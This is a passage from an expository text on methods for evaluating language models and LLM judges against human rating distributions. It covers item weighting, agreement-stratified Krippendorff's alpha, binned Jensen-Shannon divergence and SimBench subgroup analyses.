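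Kendall's coefficient has the same problem if the evaluator adds up concordant and discordant pairs over all items. A ten-option item has 45 pairs and a yes/no item has one. Suppose a model has a τ of 0.60 on one ten-option item and predicts the wrong majority on nine yes/no items. The average τ is −0.84, but pooling the pairs gives (36 − 18)/54 = 0.33. Both calculations use only pairs of options within the same item, so the difference comes entirely from how they weight the items.

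Equal weights per item are a sensible default, but the choice of items can still bias the result. Shayegh and Kazemi show this for translation systems. If the systems in a comparison differ mostly in how well they preserve meaning, scorers that detect errors of meaning will rank higher, and if they differ mostly in fluency, other scorers will. They let the evaluator explicitly set the balance between meaning and fluency, then find the weights closest to equal that achieve it. They also report the effective sample size, 1/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted systems that would give the same Σw².

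The same calculation works for survey items. If 90 questions are about politics and 10 about health, an evaluator who cares equally about both topics can give each topic half the weight. The effective sample size then falls from 100 to 36, because ten health questions make up half the score. An evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the results and report the unweighted score too. To compute a confidence interval, the evaluator has to resample whole items, not single options.

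Papers rarely describe these choices. Cavalin and colleagues checked 345 machine translation papers from 2020 to 2023. Of these, 341 reported BLEU, but only 10 stated how they had combined the sentences. One sentence is usually enough to describe the choices, for example: "We report the mean τ-b over 412 of 450 items with equal weights, exclude 38 items on which people's answers were all tied, and score tied predictions as 0."

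## Splitting the average to find failures

Even when a paper describes exactly how it averaged its scores, the average doesn't show whether most of the errors come from one kind of question or one group of people. To find such failures, an evaluator can split the average by how much people agree, by group or by answer option, and look at the spread of the item scores.

### Items that people agree on

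Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, tested how well language models can replace human judges. One of their datasets was MNLI, in which five people label whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet for 20 labels per item and took the most common one. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

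An α of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Items | Share of items | α among people | α between judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three of five agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

On the unanimous items, the judge contradicted all five people 11% of the time, although the first row suggests that it is as good as a person. It seems to beat people only on items where they disagree with each other.

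That lead is misleading because the human column compares individual labels with each other, while the judge's column compares the judge's label with the majority label. If five people split 3–2, only 4 of the 10 pairs agree, barely more than the third expected by chance with three equally common labels. So α among people has to be close to zero on the most disputed items. The judge can still match the majority label on those items, however narrow the majority was.

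Elangovan and colleagues showed the problem with a simulation. Two simulated annotators label each item, and a third labeller picks labels at random. With two equally common labels, chance disagreement is 1/2, so if the annotators disagree on a share d of the items, their α is 1 − 2d. The random labeller's α is 0 whatever d is, so it looks better than the annotators when they disagree on more than half of the items.

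A random labeller would score about 0 on the most disputed MNLI items, close to the 0.04 among people. The judge's 0.37 shows that it can often predict the majority label, but not that it judges these items better than a person would.

### A fairer human baseline

The judges in that study are old, but *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models in ratings of code and of texts about code. It also compared each person with the median of the other raters, which is closer to how the judge is scored.

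Six people rated how well commit messages, which are short notes on code changes, explained the reason for a change. On the disputed half of the messages, GPT-4 agreed with the median rating (α = 0.63) more than the raters agreed with one another (α = 0.40). Most of this lead disappeared when a single rater was compared with the median of the other five, which gave an α of 0.57. The remaining difference was not statistically significant.

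Even this baseline is too low if the same ratings decide which items count as disputed. When five people split 3–2, each person in the minority disagrees with three of the other four, and each person in the majority faces a 2–2 tie, so nobody agrees with a majority of the others. To measure this effect, He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's role. On disputed summaries of Java code, that person appeared to lead the other raters by 0.48 when rating how well the summary covered the code, compared with 0.26 for GPT-4-turbo. Selecting disputed items can therefore give any judge a large lead.

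Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges. On summaries whose coverage all three people rated the same, their α ranged from 0.52 to 0.68. On the disputed Python summaries, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.40, compared with −0.02 for the human baseline.

α can be low on unanimous items even when the model makes few errors. If almost every item has the same label, little disagreement is expected by chance, so a few errors are enough to bring α down to zero. In another test by Elangovan and colleagues, Llama 3 70B judged whether 60 chatbot replies were understandable. It matched the human majority on 97% of them, but its α was −0.01. An evaluator should also report the percentage of matches for each level of human agreement.

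Splitting by agreement also makes datasets easier to compare. The same model scored 0.93 on those replies and 0.74 on the factual consistency of summaries, measured by Randolph's kappa, which assumes all labels are equally likely. But people were unanimous on 97% of the replies and only 66% of the summaries. On unanimous items alone, the scores were 0.93 and 0.87, so most of the gap came from the summaries having more disputed items.

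Splitting the DICES safety ratings by how much people agreed showed that the model failed even on the clearest cases, where ambiguity can't explain the errors. It matched the majority on only 34% of the conversations with at least 80% agreement, compared with 43% of those that people disagreed about most.

### Binned Jensen-Shannon divergence

Comparing a judge with the majority label assumes that each item has one correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an item can have several correct ratings if it is ambiguous or if people disagree about it for principled reasons. Comparing distributions would avoid this assumption, but three ratings per item are too few to estimate a distribution reliably.

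Elangovan and colleagues therefore combine items into bins and compute a binned JSD:

1. Find the median human rating of each item.
2. Put all items with the same median into one bin.
3. In each bin, pool the human ratings into one distribution and the judge's ratings into another.
4. Compute the JSD between the two distributions.
5. Average the results, weighting each bin by its share of the items.

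If bin r holds nᵣ of the n items, and its pooled human and judge distributions are Pᵣ and Qᵣ, then

binned JSD = Σ (nᵣ/n) × JSD(Pᵣ, Qᵣ)

For labels without an order, the most common label replaces the median.

The paper illustrates the measure with three items and two judges:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 2, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 2 | 2, 3, 3 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Judge 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
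| Judge 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Judge 1 always gives a rating that one of the three people chose, and judge 2 never does. Yet Spearman's ρ with the median is 0 for judge 1 and 0.87 for judge 2. Binned JSD, where lower is better, ranks the judges correctly, with 0.46 bits for judge 1 and 0.64 for judge 2.

The example also shows the main weakness of binning, which is that errors on different items can cancel when distributions are averaged before they are compared. In the first bin, both judges gave one 1 and one 3, so their pooled distributions are identical even though Judge 2 was wrong on both items. Only the third item separates the judges. Scoring each item and then averaging separates them much more clearly, at 0.46 and 1.00 bits. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that binning can hide errors on single items. If every human rater gives an item 1 and the judge gives it 4, the pooled result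 may barely change. They recommend also reporting correlations for the items on which people agree.

The paper's formula defines the JS divergence in bits, but its code uses SciPy's default, the JS distance with natural logarithms. The code's values for the two judges, 0.56 and 0.65, are therefore on a scale with a maximum of 0.83. The results below are probably on that scale too.

### When the two measures disagree

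The paper's most striking contrast comes from SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries. Three experts rated each summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and Mistral Large 2 was one of the model judges.

| Summaries | Share | α with human median | ρ with human median | Binned JS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| All three experts agree | 12% | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Two of three agree | 66% | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
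| All three differ | 21% | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

ρ is slightly better on the unanimous summaries than on all summaries, but the distance is almost twice as large. One reason is that the judge avoided the ends of the scale. It never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although more than 24% of the summaries had a median of 5. Compressing the scale this way can still leave the summaries in a good order, which keeps ρ high.

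Part of the increase in distance is mechanical, because the human ratings in a bin of unanimous items are all on one number and any spread in the judge's ratings adds to the distance. For medians of 2 to 4, about 60% of the individual human ratings in SummEval equal the median. A judge that reproduced this spread perfectly in every bin would have a distance of 0 on all summaries together, but 0.40 on the unanimous ones, where 60% of its ratings would be on the experts' number.

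That judge might not be making a mistake, either. If each expert has a 60% chance of choosing 4, a 20% chance of choosing 3 and a 20% chance of choosing 5, three experts will agree by chance on 23% of summaries. The experts in SummEval agreed on 12%, so some of the unanimous summaries may not be clear cases.

But 0.69 is well above 0.40, and if all bins were alike, it would mean the judge gave the unanimous rating only about 15% of the time. The judge seems to fail on many clear cases, but the distance does not show whether it misses by one step or four, because JSD does not account for the order of the scale. The Wasserstein distance or the mean error in each bin would show this.

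### Instruction tuning and human entropy

With enough respondents, an evaluator can split items by the entropy of the reference distribution instead of by exact agreement. Dividing the entropy by its maximum, log₂ of the number of options, gives a normalised entropy that is 0 when respondents all agree and 1 when they split evenly across the options. The tram question has a normalised entropy of 1.295/1.585 = 0.82.

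Hu and colleagues used this split to compare 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on SimBench. On the questions with the most consensus, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit fell steadily as entropy rose, disappeared near an entropy of 0.8 and then became a loss. The correlation between entropy and the benefit was −0.94. A single average over all questions would have hidden both the gain and the loss.

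That correlation is between averages over groups of questions, and entropy predicts the result on a single question much less accurately. In a regression on individual questions, entropy, the model and the dataset together explained only 17% of the variation in TVD. The direction of the effect was still clear, with TVD falling by 0.25 for base models and rising by 0.10 for tuned models between unanimity and an even split.

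Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to two opposing effects. Using mediation analysis, they estimated that tuning loses 1.7 points by making predictions less spread out (lower output entropy) and gains 6.5 points through everything else it changes. They think the gain probably comes from following instructions better.

One reason for caution is that the comparison changes the extraction method along with the training, because SimBench uses token probabilities only for base models. Another is that any model with fairly even predictions will score well when people are evenly split, just as a confident model has an advantage on unanimous items it gets right. Reporting the score of an even-split prediction at each level of entropy would help distinguish models that predict where people disagree from models that tend to give even predictions regardless.

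### Groups and subjects

SimBench also tests whether a model can predict the answers of a specific group. For each question, Hu and colleagues subtracted the score for the whole population from the score for the group. The average drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they are:

| Groups defined by | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religiosity or religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
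| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

The researchers chose questions on which groups differed strongly, so the drops are probably smaller on typical questions. The smallest drops may partly reflect sampling noise, since each group has fewer respondents than the whole survey.

A comparison between groups and the whole population has to use the same questions. On the same questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell by 3.1 points when it had to predict a group. Groups look easier in the overall averages, with a TVD of 0.183 on the group test cases and 0.197 on the whole-population cases, but those two sets contain different questions.

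Splitting the scores by subject shows other failures. On datasets about Machiavellianism, conspiracy beliefs and how funny jokes are, even the best models often did worse than a prediction that gives every answer equal probability. These three datasets supply only 281 of the 7,167 whole-population test cases, so they hardly affect the average. For a researcher simulating a survey on conspiracy beliefs, that dataset's score is more relevant than the average.

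### Emotions one by one

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* reports the spread of the item scores and the results for each option. The study used 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people each had labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". Four language models labelled every comment 40 times. A fifth model, RoBERTa, is much smaller, but its developer had trained it on this dataset. The table gives the JSD in bits:

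| Model | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the dataset | 0.299 | 0.236 | 0.233 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.454 | 0.279 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.325 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.566 | 0.278 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.579 | 0.305 |

RoBERTa's mean is well above its median because a minority of comments have high scores. GPT-5.4-mini has a slightly lower mean than Llama but a larger spread, and the mean alone can't show which model fails badly more often.

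For every model, JSD was lowest on comments with full agreement and highest on those where no two people shared a label. The binned result for Mistral showed the opposite, partly because binning doesn't score each comment separately. If three people choose three different emotions, a model that puts all its probability on one of them has a JSD of about 0.46 bits. On a unanimous comment, an equally confident model scores 0 if it picks the agreed label. Binning pools many disputed comments, which smooths out such differences. A rise or fall in JSD with agreement is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline for the same comments.

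The overall means also depend on how the researchers chose the comments. A quarter of the comments in their sample had full disagreement, compared with 6.3% in the original dataset. To estimate the average for the original dataset, an evaluator would have to weight the mean at each level of agreement by that level's share of the dataset.

The results differed even more by emotion. For each emotion, the researchers computed ρ between the human and predicted shares across comments. It was 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, which people often express with an obvious word such as "thanks", but only 0.06 to 0.18 for realization. On average, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude and Llama overpredicted disapproval by 16 to 27 percentage points. Qwen overpredicted it by only 2 points, but overpredicted "neutral" by 16. Some emotions, such as grief, which appeared in only 23 comments, are too rare for firm conclusions.

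The paper argues that Qwen has the lowest JSD of the four language models because its cautious predictions avoid large errors, not because it captures human judgments better. The evidence is mixed. On the Reddit comments, Qwen also had the highest average ρ over the emotions (0.32, against 0.27 to 0.30), which weakens the argument. The argument is stronger on a second dataset, where people rated how pleasant a sentence made them feel. Qwen had the smallest average error across the paper's three rating scales, but its pleasantness ratings correlated least with people's (0.49, compared with 0.67 for GPT-5.4-mini).

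### A procedure for finding failures

The evaluator should choose the splits before seeing any scores, including the boundaries between low and high entropy and the smallest number of items that counts as a group. Otherwise the evaluator could easily find a split that makes a model look good or bad. The tests also need a correction, such as the one He and colleagues used to limit false discoveries, because with 20 groups and a 5% significance level, one group on average will look different by chance.

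The next step is to plot the item scores. Chen and colleagues found that models' average JSD improved after they reasoned about an item, and used a box plot to check whether a few outliers had caused this. The improvement was widespread. A second measure is still necessary, because on the MNLI items four of their seven models had a better average JSD after reasoning but chose the most common human label less often.

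Along with the mean, the evaluator can report the median, the 95th percentile and the average of the worst 5% of items. Some bad scores are only noise. With five options and 100 respondents per item, about one perfect prediction in a thousand will exceed 0.033 bits, more than four times the noise floor. The simulation used to estimate the noise floor also shows how far the upper tail would extend by chance.

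The evaluator then splits the scores by entropy and reports three figures for each part: the number of items, the noise floor and the score of a prediction that spreads probability evenly. If an item has at least six raters, half of them can determine whether it counts as disputed and the other half can supply the reference distribution. This prevents the selection effect that made a human rater look better than other people. For a leaderboard that needs a single number, He et al. propose a score that gives less weight to disputed items. On their commit messages, the disputed half received only 17% of the weight.

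Finally, someone has to read the worst items. Elangovan and colleagues print six sentence pairs on which all five people agreed and Llama 3.1 8B chose another label. In one pair, the first sentence is about two women embracing and the second is about men fighting outside a deli. People called this a contradiction, but the model answered "neutral". It also answered "neutral" in three of the other five pairs, which suggests that it is too reluctant to draw a conclusion. Reading can also reveal errors in the reference. In a pair outside those six, families are queuing at an amusement park, and two of the five people said this implies that people are queuing at a restaurant, which is more likely a labelling mistake than a real difference of opinion.

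A pattern found this way is only a hypothesis, because the evaluator picked the items for their bad scores. Testing it requires new items, such as more sentence pairs that people agree are contradictory.
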